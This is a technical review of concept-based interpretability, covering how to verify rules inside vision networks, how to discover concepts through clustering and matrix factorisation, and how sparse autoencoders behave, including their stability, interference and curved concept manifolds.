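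For example, suppose a layer has two activations, which are equal and lie between 1 and 3 in every truck picture. The strength of "ears" is the first activation, and the strength of "wheels" is the second plus 0.5. "Wheels" is then stronger than "ears" by 0.5 in every truck picture. But the box from 1 to 3 for both activations also contains the point (3, 1), where "ears" has a strength of 3 and "wheels" only 1.5. The solver therefore reports a counterexample that matches no truck picture.

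The researchers tested specifications for the classes "truck" and "car", using only comparisons that held for more than 95% of the training pictures. Restricting the box to correctly classified pictures made the violations smaller, and splitting each class into ten or eleven smaller boxes, according to which units were active, reduced them further. Different specifications failed in different boxes. The full list held in only three boxes, each of which was a single point because it contained just one picture. When the researchers checked CLIP itself as a classifier, the solver found a counterexample every time, even in boxes that extended only a quarter of a standard deviation on either side of the average activations.

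A counterexample may therefore reveal a fault in the network, or it may only mean that the box is too large. Mangal and colleagues suspect that noise in the region was often the cause. A proof would cover every picture whose activations fall in the box, but its relevance to wheels would depend on the translation into CLIP's space. If M·h(x) + d resembles the vector for "wheels" whenever the picture shows a road, the solver can correctly prove a specification that has little to do with wheels.

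To validate the translation, the researchers counted how often the expected comparisons held on test pictures of each class. Nearly all held for trucks and cars, except those involving written text. But the comparisons could hold even if the translation reflected only the class of the picture. CLIP associates trucks with wheels, so a truck photographed from above with no wheels visible might still score higher for wheels than for ears. A stronger test would compare pictures of trucks with and without visible wheels. Dankworth and Schwalbe (2025), in *Attack logics, not outputs*, warn that CLIP may not reliably distinguish terms with small visual differences, such as "circle" and "octagon". They also caution that the method examines only one layer, although simple visual concepts may be easier to find in earlier ones.

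### Searching for inputs that break a rule

Proving a rule means ruling out every counterexample, but disproving it takes only one. Dankworth and Schwalbe propose searching for counterexamples with adversarial attacks, which are changes to an input, often too small to see, that cause a wrong output. An ordinary attack on a traffic-sign classifier changes a picture until the network no longer outputs "stop sign". Theirs would try to break the rule

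red and octagonal → stop sign,

so the attached embeddings must still find "red" and "octagonal" while the network no longer outputs "stop sign". An attack that works by making the sign look grey to the network would not count.

Fuzzy logic makes the search practical because the rule's truth value changes smoothly with the picture. Suppose "red" has the value 0.9 and "octagonal" 0.8. In Product logic, "red and octagonal" is 0.72. If "stop sign" has the value 0.95, the rule's value is 1 − 0.72 + 0.72 × 0.95 = 0.96. If altering the picture reduces the value of "stop sign" to 0.2 and leaves the others unchanged, the rule's value falls to 0.42. The gradient shows which pixel changes lower this value fastest, so existing attack methods work with little adaptation.

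The paper proves that the outputs breaking such a rule are a subset of those that count as a success for an ordinary attack, and calls this a reduced search space. But a smaller set of targets does not make the search faster, and it could make successful examples harder to find. Dankworth and Schwalbe hypothesize that the examples will be especially useful for retraining, since each one exposes a faulty inference, but they report no experiments. Retraining might also change the activations so much that the attached embeddings stop working.

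A weak concept detector is a bigger danger here than in ordinary testing because the search exploits its mistakes. The attack can break the rule by making the detector read a blue circular sign as red and octagonal, even if the network is right not to call it a stop sign. The researchers expect concepts to be easier to attack than the logic that connects them. Someone would therefore have to look at each counterexample, or test it with an independent detector, before blaming the network. Finding no counterexamples does not prove that the network follows the rule, since a better search might find one.

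### Checking a network's own rules

In all these methods, people apply the rule to the network from outside. In *Interpretable Concept-Based Memory Reasoning*, Debot, Giannini and colleagues (2024) instead train a new model that computes its answer with explicit rules. The model belongs to the same broad family as concept bottleneck models. One neural network predicts the concepts in a picture, and another selects a rule from a learned rulebook. In each rule, every concept is required, forbidden or irrelevant. The model then uses plain logic to apply the selected rule to the predicted concepts.

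Suppose the rulebook for "apple" has two rules. The first requires "round", and the second requires "round" and "not blue". If s₁ and s₂ stand for the selection of each rule, the model predicts "apple" exactly when

(s₁ and round) or (s₂ and round and not blue),

with exactly one of s₁ and s₂ true. An engineer can now ask whether the model could ever call something an apple that it does not consider round. There are two possible selections and four combinations of the concepts, which makes eight cases. In every case where the answer is "apple", "round" is true, so the property holds, whichever rule the model selects. The property "never predict apple when blue is present" fails, because the first rule accepts a round, blue object. Model checking, a standard technique for testing all possible states of a system, can do the same for larger rulebooks.

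This avoids the problem that made most of the proofs in Con_spec fail. Each concept is either true or false, so the possible combinations are finite. The proof therefore doesn't need a box around realistic activations, and the result holds for every picture the model could receive. The result also describes the computation that produces the answer, whereas an embedding attached to an existing network may detect a concept that the network ignores. But like other models built around concepts, this model needs its own training, so the method can't verify a pedestrian detector already in use.

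The guarantee applies only to the predicted concepts. If the concept predictor fails to recognise the colour of a blue ball, the model may call the ball an apple even after a proof that it never does so when "blue" is present. The part that selects the rule is also an ordinary neural network, and it can make the rules almost meaningless. Debot and colleagues prove that the selector can produce any answer for any picture with three rules: one that is always satisfied, one that requires every concept to be present and one that requires every concept to be absent. They use this to show that the model can in theory be as accurate as an unrestricted network, but it also means that the selector could determine every answer by itself. Model checking would expose such a rulebook, because a rule that is always satisfied violates every requirement that a concept be present or absent before the model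 may predict the class. To discourage such rules, Debot and colleagues train the model to favour rules that resemble typical combinations of concepts in the data.

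## Discovering concepts without labels

Concept discovery finds concepts in a network without starting from a list of them. The user chooses a trained network, a layer and a set of pictures, often all of one class, and software cuts the pictures into pieces. The part of the network up to that layer, h, computes activations for each piece. An algorithm then looks for a few patterns that recur across these activations, either by grouping pieces with similar activations or by writing each piece's activations as a sum of shared vectors. The user looks at the pieces that show each pattern most strongly and names the pattern, for example "hooked beak".

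*CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2022) uses every picture that the network assigns to a class, including those it gets wrong, because leaving out the errors could hide the biases that cause them.

### Clustering image segments

In *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (2019), Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues applied their method, ACE, to 100 classes of the image classifier Inception-V3, using 50 pictures for each class. They divided every picture three times, into 15, 50 and 80 segments, so that large segments could capture objects and small ones could capture textures. They then resized each segment to fit the network's input, filled the gaps with grey and computed the network's activations.

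ACE groups the segments with k-means clustering. The algorithm starts with k centres in the latent space, assigns each segment to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its segments, and repeats the last two steps until nothing changes. The researchers set k to 25 and kept only the 40 segments nearest to each centre. They discarded clusters whose segments came from only a few pictures and ranked the rest by TCAV score.

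Some of the clusters looked like duplicates. ACE returned wavy, calm and shiny sea as three concepts, and the researchers left open whether the network represents them differently or the algorithm had split one concept. Vielhaben, Blücher and Strodthoff (2023), in *Multi-dimensional concept discovery (MCD)*, criticise how ACE makes its segments. It cuts up the pictures without using the network, so a segment may not match anything the network treats as a unit, and resizing and padding the segments produces pictures unlike those in the training data. ACE's filtering can also remove concepts that matter to a few predictions. A copyright watermark in only three of the 50 pictures could decide those three predictions, but ACE would probably discard its cluster as infrequent.

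### Letting one patch hold several concepts

K-means assigns each segment to exactly one cluster, which is awkward when a segment shows both a beak and green feathers. *Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors* (Zhang, Madumal and colleagues, 2020) replaces the clustering with non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF). Its method, ICE, also uses the activation vectors at each spatial position of a late convolutional layer instead of segments.

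Put the activations of all the patches into a table A, with one row for each patch. NMF looks for two smaller tables U and W such that

A ≈ UW.

Each row of W is a concept vector, and each row of U lists how strongly the concepts are present in one patch. The algorithm minimises the sum of the squared differences between A and UW. Every entry of U and W must be zero or positive, so concepts cannot cancel each other out.

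Suppose a layer has three activations. A patch showing a beak gives (2, 0, 1), a patch showing green feathers gives (0, 3, 0), and a patch showing both gives (2, 3, 1). With two concepts, NMF can rebuild the activations of all three patches exactly, using (2, 0, 1) and (0, 3, 0) as the concept vectors. With two clusters, the best k-means solution groups the third patch with the feather patch, because the squared distance between them is 5, compared with 9 from the beak patch. That cluster's centre lies halfway between its two patches.

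| Patch | Activations | NMF coefficients | Rebuilt by NMF | Rebuilt by k-means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beak | (2, 0, 1) | 1, 0 | (2, 0, 1) | (2, 0, 1) |
| Green feathers | (0, 3, 0) | 0, 1 | (0, 3, 0) | (1, 3, 0.5) |
| Both | (2, 3, 1) | 1, 1 | (2, 3, 1) | (1, 3, 0.5) |

K-means represents a patch with a beak and a patch without one as if each had half a beak. A third cluster would fix this here, but "beak with green feathers" would then be a separate concept, and each further combination would need its own cluster.

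Principal component analysis (PCA) instead picks the directions along which the activations vary most, with each direction at right angles to the others. For the three patches, its first direction is about (−0.44, 0.87, −0.22), which means "more green and less beak". This direction summarizes the data efficiently but is an odd concept.

Zhang and colleagues compared the three techniques by running the rebuilt activations through the rest of the network. PCA preserved the predictions best, NMF did almost as well, and k-means was the worst. People found PCA's concepts harder to recognise than NMF's in all three settings, but NMF was significantly better than k-means in only one, so its advantage over k-means is clearer for fidelity to the network than for intelligibility. In *Concept-based Explanations using Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors and Decision Tree*, Mutahar and Miller (2022)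 later replaced the linear model that ICE fits to its concepts with a decision tree, and report that people found the result easier to interpret.

### Random crops and earlier layers

A single activation pixel can depend on a large part of the input image. Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019) note in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks* that each activation pixel in the fifth convolutional layer of the VGG16 network depends on a square of 164 by 164 input pixels, which is more than half the area of a 224 by 224 image.

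CRAFT avoids this mixing by enlarging random crops of the pictures and running each one through the network separately, so nothing outside the crop can affect its activations. Many networks are trained on cropped pictures, so enlarged crops are less unusual inputs than ACE's grey-padded segments. CRAFT then averages each crop's activations over all positions and applies NMF to the averages.

Fel and colleagues also object that ICE treats grass at the top of a picture and grass at the bottom as different concepts. This objection does not fit the method as Zhang and colleagues describe it, because they combine the activation pixels from all positions and learn one set of vectors for them.

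CRAFT can also split a concept into sub-concepts using an earlier layer. A classifier has to separate the classes by its last layer, so activations for pictures of the same class move closer together in the late layers, and concepts that were distinct earlier can merge. When a concept is hard to interpret, CRAFT takes the 10% of crops in which the concept is strongest and factors their activations at an earlier layer.

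The researchers showed people a crop that belonged to both a concept and one of its sub-concepts, and asked which group of pictures it fitted better. About 75% of the answers favoured the sub-concept. People would probably choose a smaller group of more similar pictures anyway, so the result supports the claim that sub-concepts are more coherent, but not that the network uses them.

### Giving a concept more than one direction

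A tyre looks different from the side and from the front, so a network's activations for it may vary along several directions. Vielhaben and colleagues therefore represent a concept by a subspace (a line, a plane or a higher-dimensional equivalent through the origin).

Vielhaben and colleagues find the subspaces with the two-step algorithm from *Sparse Subspace Clustering* (2012). The algorithm first writes each activation vector as a combination of as few of the others as possible. For example, (3, 3, 0) is 0.6 times (4, 1, 0) plus 0.6 times (1, 4, 0), and a vector such as (0, 0, 5) does not help to produce it. This links the three vectors that lie in the same plane, even though (4, 1, 0) and (1, 4, 0) are some distance apart. The algorithm then groups the vectors by these links. Finally, the researchers use PCA within each group to find the directions that span its subspace.

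Any activation vector can be split into one part for each concept and a remainder outside all the concept subspaces. The length of each part shows how strongly that concept is present. The split is unique only if no subspace overlaps the combined span of the others beyond the origin. The paper assumes only that no two subspaces overlap, which is not enough. For example, three different lines through the origin of a plane meet only there, but any point in the plane can be written as a sum of vectors along them in many ways.

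The researchers tested the concepts on ten classes by deleting the image regions for one concept at a time, starting with the most important, and recording how fast the network's accuracy fell. PCA and a version of their own method with subspaces at right angles found only one relevant concept, since deleting further concepts made little difference. A network need not represent "wheel" and "windscreen" at right angles, so this constraint probably prevents a method from separating related parts. Among the methods that found several relevant concepts, accuracy fell fastest with the unrestricted subspaces. But the researchers acknowledge that a fast fall is not enough to show that a method separates concepts well, because a single concept covering the whole object would produce the fastest fall.

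Subspaces can be hard to name because they have no single direction that means "more of the concept". For a police van, the researchers suggested "windows/livery" for the first concept and "livery" for the second.

### Searching for concepts that suffice

The methods above do not check during the search whether their concepts are enough to determine the output. Yeh and colleagues use a logical example to show how badly an incomplete set of concepts can fail. Suppose a network answers "yes" when exactly one of two concepts is present, and each concept independently appears in half of the pictures. We can predict every answer if we know whether each concept is present, but we can only guess if we know about just one of them.

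The researchers measure completeness as

(accuracy using only the concepts − chance) / (the network's accuracy − chance).

If the network is right 90% of the time, guessing is right 50% of the time, and predictions made from the concepts alone are right 80% of the time, the completeness is (80 − 50)/(90 − 50) = 0.75. In the example, the completeness is 0 for the first concept alone and 1 for the two together.

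Their discovery method optimizes for completeness while searching for concepts. It scores each patch by its similarity to the concept vectors and sets low scores to zero. A small network turns the scores back into activations, which pass through the unchanged second half of the original network, g. Training adjusts the concept vectors and the small network together to make the correct class more probable. Another term in the training objective rewards vectors that are close to a group of real patches and different from one another. Without this term, one vector per class might be enough, and a "parrot" prediction would be explained only by the image's resemblance to a parrot.

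A high completeness score is only limited evidence that the concepts explain the original network. The small network has 500 hidden units, so it may combine the concepts in ways the original network does not. The score also measures agreement with the correct labels, not with the network's outputs, so a complete set of concepts may not reproduce the network's mistakes. Vielhaben and colleagues object more generally to rewarding interpretability during the search, because this can make a network appear more interpretable than it is.

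### The encoder and decoder view

*A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* (Fel et al., 2023) proposed a common description of these methods, and Kůr and colleagues build on it. An encoder E turns activations into concept coefficients, and a decoder D turns the coefficients back into activations. In the NMF example, E maps (2, 3, 1) to (1, 1), and D maps (1, 1) back to (2, 3, 1). The methods differ mainly in the constraints they place on the coefficients and the concept vectors.

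| Method | Coefficients for one patch | Concept vectors |
|---|---|---|
| K-means (ACE) | A single 1, the rest 0 | Cluster centres |
| PCA | Any numbers | At right angles to one another |
| NMF (ICE, CRAFT) | Zero or positive | Entries zero or positive |
| Multi-dimensional concept discovery | Several numbers for each concept | Several for each concept, at any angle |
| Completeness-aware discovery | Similarities to the vectors, low ones set to zero | Any direction; the decoder is a small network |

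Sparse autoencoders also fit this description. Schwalbe treats clustering and matrix factorisation as two families, but here k-means is a factorisation in which each input has one coefficient equal to 1 and the rest equal to 0.

If we replace a picture's activations with the rebuilt ones, the output is g(D(E(h(x)))), which may differ from the network's own output, g(h(x)). An explanation based on the concepts describes g(D(E(h(x)))), so it applies to the network only as far as the two outputs agree.

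### Keeping the predictions the same

A small error in the rebuilt activations can change the output a lot. If g multiplies an activation by 50, an error of 0.1 in that activation changes the score by 5. NMF gives this error the same weight as an equal error in an activation that doesn't affect the score.

Bhusal, Rampazzi and colleagues (2025), in *FACE*, therefore add a second term to NMF and minimise

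½‖A − UW‖² + λ·KL(p‖q).

The first term is the usual reconstruction error. In the second, p stands for the class probabilities that the network computes from the original activations, and q for those it computes from the reconstructed ones. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is 0 if p and q are the same and grows as they differ more. λ sets the weight of the second term.

The researchers compared FACE with ICE and CRAFT on two networks and three image datasets, using 25 concepts per class. They also removed concepts in order of importance and measured how quickly accuracy fell (deletion), then added them back and measured how quickly it recovered (insertion). These are the results for ResNet-34 on ImageNet; higher is better in the last two columns.

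| Method | Reconstruction error | KL divergence | Deletion | Insertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICE | 0.296 | 0.359 | 0.484 | 0.908 |
| CRAFT | 0.451 | 0.240 | 0.752 | 0.932 |
| FACE | 0.497 | 0.220 | 0.891 | 0.969 |

FACE rebuilt the activations least accurately but preserved the predictions best. Its lead over CRAFT in KL divergence was small here but larger for the other network, MobileNetV2 (0.221 against 0.400). For the class "train", CRAFT's rebuilt activations led to the correct prediction for only 40% of the pictures that the network had originally classified correctly, compared with all of them for FACE.

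The low KL divergence is unsurprising, since FACE minimises it directly. The deletion and insertion scores are better evidence because FACE does not optimise them directly. But all the averages come from correctly classified pictures, so they do not measure how well FACE explains the network's errors. Increasing λ, the weight on the predictions, does not always help, since deletion and insertion scores on ImageNet and COCO dropped sharply once it reached about 1,000. The researchers did not test whether people understand the resulting concepts.

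The FACE paper also cites a mathematical guarantee that the absolute differences between p and q, added over all classes, cannot exceed the square root of twice the KL divergence. This guarantee is weak for the values that FACE reached on ImageNet. For a divergence of 0.22, the limit is 0.66, so a third of the probability could still move to different classes.

### When the original concepts can be recovered

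Suppose that a few concepts really did generate the activations, each by adding its own vector. The concepts are identifiable if every solution that fits the data and obeys the method's constraints contains the same vectors, apart from their order and length. With several concepts and no constraints, this never happens. For any invertible table R,

UW = (UR)(R⁻¹W),

so we can mix the concept vectors, adjust the coefficients to match and fit the data equally well. Both Bhusal and colleagues and Yeh and colleagues cite a more general result by Locatello and colleagues (2019), that unsupervised learning cannot recover meaningful factors without built-in assumptions.

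Non-negativity is one such assumption, and in the example of the beak and the feathers it is enough. Any other pair of vectors that produced the three patches would need a negative number somewhere. But this depends on having patches that show one concept without the other. Suppose the patches had been (4, 3, 2), (2, 6, 1) and (2, 3, 1), which all contain both concepts. NMF could use (2, 0, 1) and (0, 3, 0), but it could also use (4, 3, 2) and (2, 6, 1), meaning "mostly beak" and "mostly feathers", because the third patch is one third of their sum. Both solutions are exact and non-negative, so we can't tell from the data which is right. If the two concepts always occurred in the same proportion, NMF could rebuild every patch from a single vector, without separating them.

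Such correlations are common because discovery methods usually use pictures of a single class, and nearly every picture of a parrot shows both a beak and feathers. Cutting the pictures into pieces helps because some pieces show only feathers, but it cannot separate properties that occur in the same place, such as the colour and curve of a beak.

Preserving the predictions does not solve this problem. Both solutions in the example rebuild the activations exactly, so the KL term used by Bhusal and colleagues is zero for both. They suggest that this term helps to distinguish useful concepts from spurious ones, which is plausible when the reconstruction is imperfect.

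Fel and colleagues acknowledge that NMF is not guaranteed to have a unique solution, and report that their results varied little between runs. Stable results don't establish uniqueness, because an algorithm can make the same arbitrary choice every time. Vielhaben and colleagues do not try to recover the concepts that generated the data, because the network may have learned different ones. But they still need a unique way to divide up the latent space if their concepts are to be the network's own.

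### Unexpected finds and uncertain names

For pictures of basketball, the most important concept ACE found was the players' jerseys, ahead of the ball. Ghorbani and colleagues found jerseys in 48 of the 50 training pictures they checked. Someone listing concepts for basketball would probably have started with the ball and the hoop. Similarly, the lights of a carousel mattered more to the network than its seats.

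Discovery can also suggest why a network made a particular mistake. Fel and colleagues examined a photograph of an astronaut on the Moon that a network had labelled "shovel". They named the two most influential concepts "dirt" and "ski pants". They suggest that the network associated shovels with the clothes people wear to clear snow from their driveways.

ACE can find only concepts that appear as groups of pixels, and Ghorbani and colleagues expect more abstract concepts to be difficult to extract. For instance, the position of a nose relative to a mouth may not be visible in any single segment.

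The algorithm returns only numbers and examples, so any name for a pattern is a guess, even when the pattern is real. Ghorbani and colleagues asked 30 people to describe each group of segments in one word. On average, 56% chose the most common word for a group or a synonym. For one group, 19 people wrote "human" or "person" and eight wrote "face" or "head". Both descriptions fit the examples, but a face detector would not respond to a person seen from behind.

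People's confidence is a poor guide to whether they have understood a concept. In one test by Zhang and colleagues, participants chose which of five concepts matched a highlighted part of a picture. They were right 74% of the time with NMF and 38% with PCA, yet reported about 78% confidence with both.

The same doubt applies to the names the researchers chose themselves. "Ski pants" fits the pictures of people with shovels, but the astronaut is not wearing any, so the vector may represent thick, creased cloth. For a grey-hair classifier, the top concept found by CRAFT showed hair, while ICE's showed the forehead and FACE's showed facial features. Bhusal and colleagues conclude that the network relies on facial features. FACE's better deletion and insertion scores give some reason to prefer its concept, but the researchers still described that concept by looking at a few image patches.

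One can treat a name as a hypothesis and test it with concept verification. For "ski pants", one would collect new pictures with and without ski pants, including some without them that show other thick trousers, and check whether the concept's coefficient is high only when ski pants are present. This requires labels for one concept, which is much less work than labelling in advance every concept that might matter.

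## Sparse autoencoders as a source of concepts

Sparse autoencoders, which express activations as sums of a few learned vectors, differ from the earlier factorisation methods mainly in scale. ICE and CRAFT typically return a couple of dozen concepts for one class of images, whereas a sparse autoencoder covers everything the network processes and can learn more than 100,000 vectors for a single layer.

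### More features than neurons

Researchers use such large dictionaries because of the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a layer represents more features than it has neurons. *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction* (Costa and Tolooshams, 2026) traces the hypothesis to 2022 work by Elhage and colleagues. Here, "feature" means a property that the network represents, or the dictionary vector that stands for it, not an input feature such as a pixel.

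Suppose a layer has two neurons but needs to represent three features. It can give each a vector of length 1, with 120 degrees between them:

beak (1, 0), feathers (−0.5, 0.87), water (−0.5, −0.87).

If a picture shows only a beak, the activations are (1, 0). Their dot product is 1 with the beak vector and −0.5 with each of the other two, so a threshold of zero identifies the beak. If the picture shows a beak and feathers, the activations are (0.5, 0.87) and the three products are 0.5, 0.5 and −1. The threshold still gives the right answer, though both features seem half as strong. With all three features present, the vectors cancel out and the activations are zero, so superposition works only if few features are present at once.

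Neither neuron in this layer has a meaning of its own, because the first changes with all three features and the second with two. Principal component analysis could not find the three features either, because its directions must be at right angles to each other and a two-dimensional space allows only two such directions.

A dictionary with three vectors can represent them, but it creates a new ambiguity. The three vectors add up to zero, so (1, 0) could mean either one unit of beak or three units of beak plus two each of feathers and water. A preference for few active features selects the first reading, but it does not solve NMF's problem with features that always occur together. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), no method that only rebuilds the activations can reliably separate such features without further assumptions.

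### The equations and their variants

Let h be the activations for one input, a the list of coefficients and ĥ the rebuilt activations. The encoder and decoder are then

a = ReLU(Wh + b)

ĥ = Da + c.

The columns of D are the dictionary vectors, W, b and c hold other learned numbers, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. In the standard version, as Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, describe it, training minimises

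‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(a₁ + a₂ + … + aₘ),

where m is the size of the dictionary. The first term is the reconstruction error. The second, called the L1 penalty, favours small coefficients and makes most of them zero. In the example, it is λ for the reading "one unit of beak" and 7λ for the alternative.

The penalty also shrinks the coefficients that should be large. For a picture with only a beak, the loss is (1 − a)² + λa, where a is the beak's coefficient. With λ = 0.1, the loss is lowest at a = 0.95, so the autoencoder underestimates the coefficient by 5%.

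The top-k variant keeps the k highest scores, sets the others to zero and minimises only the reconstruction error, without a penalty. This gives direct control over the number of active features, but whether a feature is active depends on the scores of the others. For example, a beak feature that is active in a plain picture may be set to zero in a crowded one because k other features scored higher. In the L1 version, by contrast, each feature is active on one side of a flat boundary, so it has the same form as a linear concept embedding, except that nobody chose the concept.

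Archetypal autoencoders instead restrict the dictionary by requiring every vector in it to be a weighted average of real activations (Fel, Lubana and colleagues, 2025, *Archetypal SAE*). This prevents the vectors from pointing outside the region where the network's activations lie. Averaging over hundreds of millions of activations is impractical, so the method first reduces the data to 32,000 cluster centres. A relaxed version lets each vector move a small distance from its average, so the autoencoder can rebuild the activations about as accurately as a top-k autoencoder.

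### Naming features automatically

People cannot name 100,000 features by hand, so researchers usually collect the passages or image patches that activate a feature most strongly and ask a language model to describe what they have in common. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) reports scores for such descriptions, using autoencoders with 32,768 features trained on the small language model Pythia-160M. Each score measures how well a description distinguished 100 passages that activated the feature from 100 that did not. The average was 0.72, where guessing would give about 0.5. One description, "adverbs that express frequency", scored 0.94, but a quarter of the descriptions scored below 0.62.

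A description can fit many of a feature's examples and still be a bad name for it. Zhang and colleagues treat a feature as the set of inputs that activate it, and they distinguish finding a feature for a concept from finding a concept for a feature. In one example, a feature is active for all tigers and all cars. A search for features that cover tigers would find it, but "tiger" would be the wrong name. Gur-Arieh and colleagues (2025), cited in *ClasSAE* (Stępień, Mazur and colleagues, 2026), found that descriptions based only on inputs are incomplete because they leave out the feature's effect on the output.

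In images, a feature can also depend on position in a way its name doesn't show. Tolooshams, Shen and Anandkumar (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability with Sparse Autoencoder Neural Operators*, moved a handwritten digit across the frame and found that an ordinary sparse autoencoder switched to different features. A feature named "seven" might therefore mean "seven in the upper left". Their alternative gives each feature a map of where it occurs instead of a single coefficient. When the digit moved, the map shifted and the features stayed the same.

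### Same data, different features

If a network had one true set of features and autoencoders found it, retraining an autoencoder should give the same features. Paulo and Belrose tested this by changing only the random initialization. They paired the features of two autoencoders to maximize the average cosine similarity, once using the encoder vectors and once using the decoder vectors. They counted a feature as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner, each with a similarity of at least 0.7.

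On Pythia-160M, the two autoencoders shared 42% of their features. On Llama 3 8B, a larger language model, autoencoders with 131,000 features shared only 30%. Among nine autoencoders trained on Pythia, on average about 35% of one autoencoder's features appeared in none of the other eight. The exact percentages depend on the similarity cutoff of 0.7, but most pairs of features were either very similar or clearly different, so another reasonable cutoff would probably give the same conclusion.

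The proportion of shared features was lower for larger dictionaries and rose with longer training. It was also higher for autoencoders with the L1 penalty than for top-k ones. Earlier studies of the language model GPT-2, which used the L1 penalty and smaller dictionaries, had found more than 90% of features in common.

Unmatched features are not necessarily noise. One that appeared in only one of two runs was described as "abbreviated country name in United States Supreme Court case citations", with a score of 0.865. A good description therefore does not show that the network itself uses the feature as a unit, and the network may have a concept that is missing from one dictionary. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up the activations but not a complete list of what the model uses.

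Fel and colleagues report that archetypal dictionaries are much more stable. They trained several kinds of dictionary with 2,000 vectors on DINOv2, a vision model, and measured stability as the average cosine similarity between matched vectors from different runs. The last column of the table shows the stable rank, which is lower when the vectors are concentrated in fewer directions.

| Method | Variation in activations reproduced | Stability | Stable rank |
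|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder, L1 | 83.9% | 0.710 | 86.8 |
| Sparse autoencoder, top-k | 89.5% | 0.542 | 141.6 |
| Semi-NMF | 67.4% | 0.925 | 5.4 |
| Convex NMF | 55.5% | 0.933 | 6.7 |
| Relaxed archetypal | 89.3% | 0.927 | 5.9 |

The relaxed archetypal version is as stable as the two variants of matrix factorisation and rebuilds the activations almost as well as the top-k version. But the three most stable methods also have by far the lowest stable ranks. Vectors concentrated in a few directions are easier to match with a high cosine similarity, so part of the gain in stability may come from how it is measured.

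The starting point may also contribute to the stability. In the published pseudocode, each dictionary vector starts at one of the cluster centres, so two runs with the same centres would start from the same dictionary. The runs that Paulo and Belrose compared started from different ones. Recomputing the centres for each run and assigning them in random order would give a harder test. As with NMF, stable results do not show that the dictionary is the right one.

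### Overlapping features

In a dictionary with more vectors than the layer has dimensions, some vectors must overlap. Researchers usually measure this interference by cosine similarity, but two overlapping features that never occur together cannot affect each other. Costa and Tolooshams therefore define the effective interference between features i and j as

Iᵢⱼ = ρᵢⱼ · πᵢⱼ · Mᵢⱼ,

where ρ is the cosine similarity of their dictionary vectors, π is how often both are active, and M is the average product of their coefficients when they are. If ρ is 0.5, two features that occur together in 1% of inputs with an average product of 4 have an interference of 0.02. So do two that occur together in 20% of inputs with an average product of 0.2.

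A negative value means that the features partly cancel. In the example with three features, "beak" and "feathers" each have a squared length of 1, but their sum has a squared length of 1 instead of 2 because the interaction subtracts 1.

These interactions were large in the autoencoders that Costa and Tolooshams trained on Pythia-160M. When the encoder and decoder could use different vectors, the positive and negative interactions together amounted to about 40% to 50% of the average squared length of the reconstructed activations. One therefore cannot divide an activation neatly into a share for each feature. The researchers caution that their measure does not show whether a feature is meaningful or affects the network's output.

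They also found that such autoencoders keep overlapping vectors in the decoder, while the encoder is largely unaffected by the overlap. A feature thus has one vector that detects it and another that it adds to the activations. The same distinction arises for supervised embeddings, so anyone comparing a feature with a concept activation vector must choose which of the feature's two vectors to use.

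### Concepts that form curves

A dictionary represents "more of the concept" as moving further in one direction. This suits a concept like "striped" better than one like the day of the week. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B's activations for temperatures, ages, colours and days lie on smooth and often curved sets, which they call manifolds. The activations for days form a loop. Moving the activations step by step from the average for "Wednesday" to the average for "Thursday" changed the model's output smoothly, which suggests that the model uses this arrangement.

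An autoencoder can represent a loop, such as the days of the week, in two ways. A few vectors can span the plane that contains the loop, as the three vectors for beak, feathers and water do. Each day then has its own mix of coefficients, and no single feature stands for a day. Or each feature can cover a short stretch of the loop, such as "around Tuesday". Bhalla and colleagues found that real autoencoders mix the two, with many redundant features that each respond to a different range of values.

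This could explain some of the instability between runs. If we rotate the three vectors by 40 degrees, they describe the loop equally well, but each vector has a cosine similarity of 0.77 with its old version. After a rotation of 60 degrees, the best match is only 0.5, and Paulo and Belrose would count none of the features as shared. A curve seems less likely to explain an unmatched feature as specific as country names in court citations.

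Curved concepts also make it risky to steer a model with a single feature, because a straight step can leave the curve and produce activations that don't correspond to any day. Bhalla and colleagues propose looking for groups of features that tend to occur together or exclude each other. This method recovered the groups without labels on artificial data with known curves. They acknowledge that the term "manifold" is partly a convention and partly a hope, because nobody has established that real activations meet the strict mathematical definition.

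### What a feature has to do with a concept

The usual argument for sparse autoencoders does not explain why a coefficient should correspond to anything a person would call a concept. Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Component Analysis*, start from the concepts instead. They treat a text as the product of hidden variables such as tense, topic and sentiment, and prove that, under certain conditions, a language model's activations for a text x are approximately

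h(x) ≈ A·ℓ(x) + b,

where ℓ(x) lists the logarithms of the probabilities of each concept value given the text. A is a fixed table of numbers and b a fixed vector.

If this is right, the usual sparsity penalty is applied to the wrong quantity. A concept that is almost certainly present (probability 0.99) has a log-probability of −0.01, while one that is almost certainly absent (probability 0.001) has a log-probability of −6.9. A penalty that pushes numbers towards zero would therefore treat the absent concept as the active one. Liu and colleagues instead drop the ReLU and apply the penalty after approximately converting the values back to probabilities.

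To test the method, they compared its features with supervised estimates for 27 concepts, from pairs of texts that differ in only one concept. The average correlation was about 0.70 to 0.80, compared with 0.60 to 0.70 for sparse autoencoders. The test gives the new method an advantage, because the supervised classifiers estimate the quantity it is designed to recover. A sparse autoencoder's coefficient is also zero for most texts, which limits how well it can correlate with a graded score.

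The theorem's conditions are also demanding. The text must leave almost no doubt about any concept, and all possible next words must reveal nearly the same information about the concepts. Yet "was" and "is" differ greatly in what they reveal about tense. The proof also concerns the representation from which the model directly computes the next word, while researchers often apply sparse autoencoders to earlier layers.

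### Finding a concept known in advance

Finding the dictionary feature that matches a known concept generally requires labelled examples, which could instead train a concept embedding directly. Stępień and colleagues point out that nothing in the training prevents a concept from being split across several features, mixed with other concepts or missing from the dictionary. Their own autoencoder uses class labels during training to assign features to classes.

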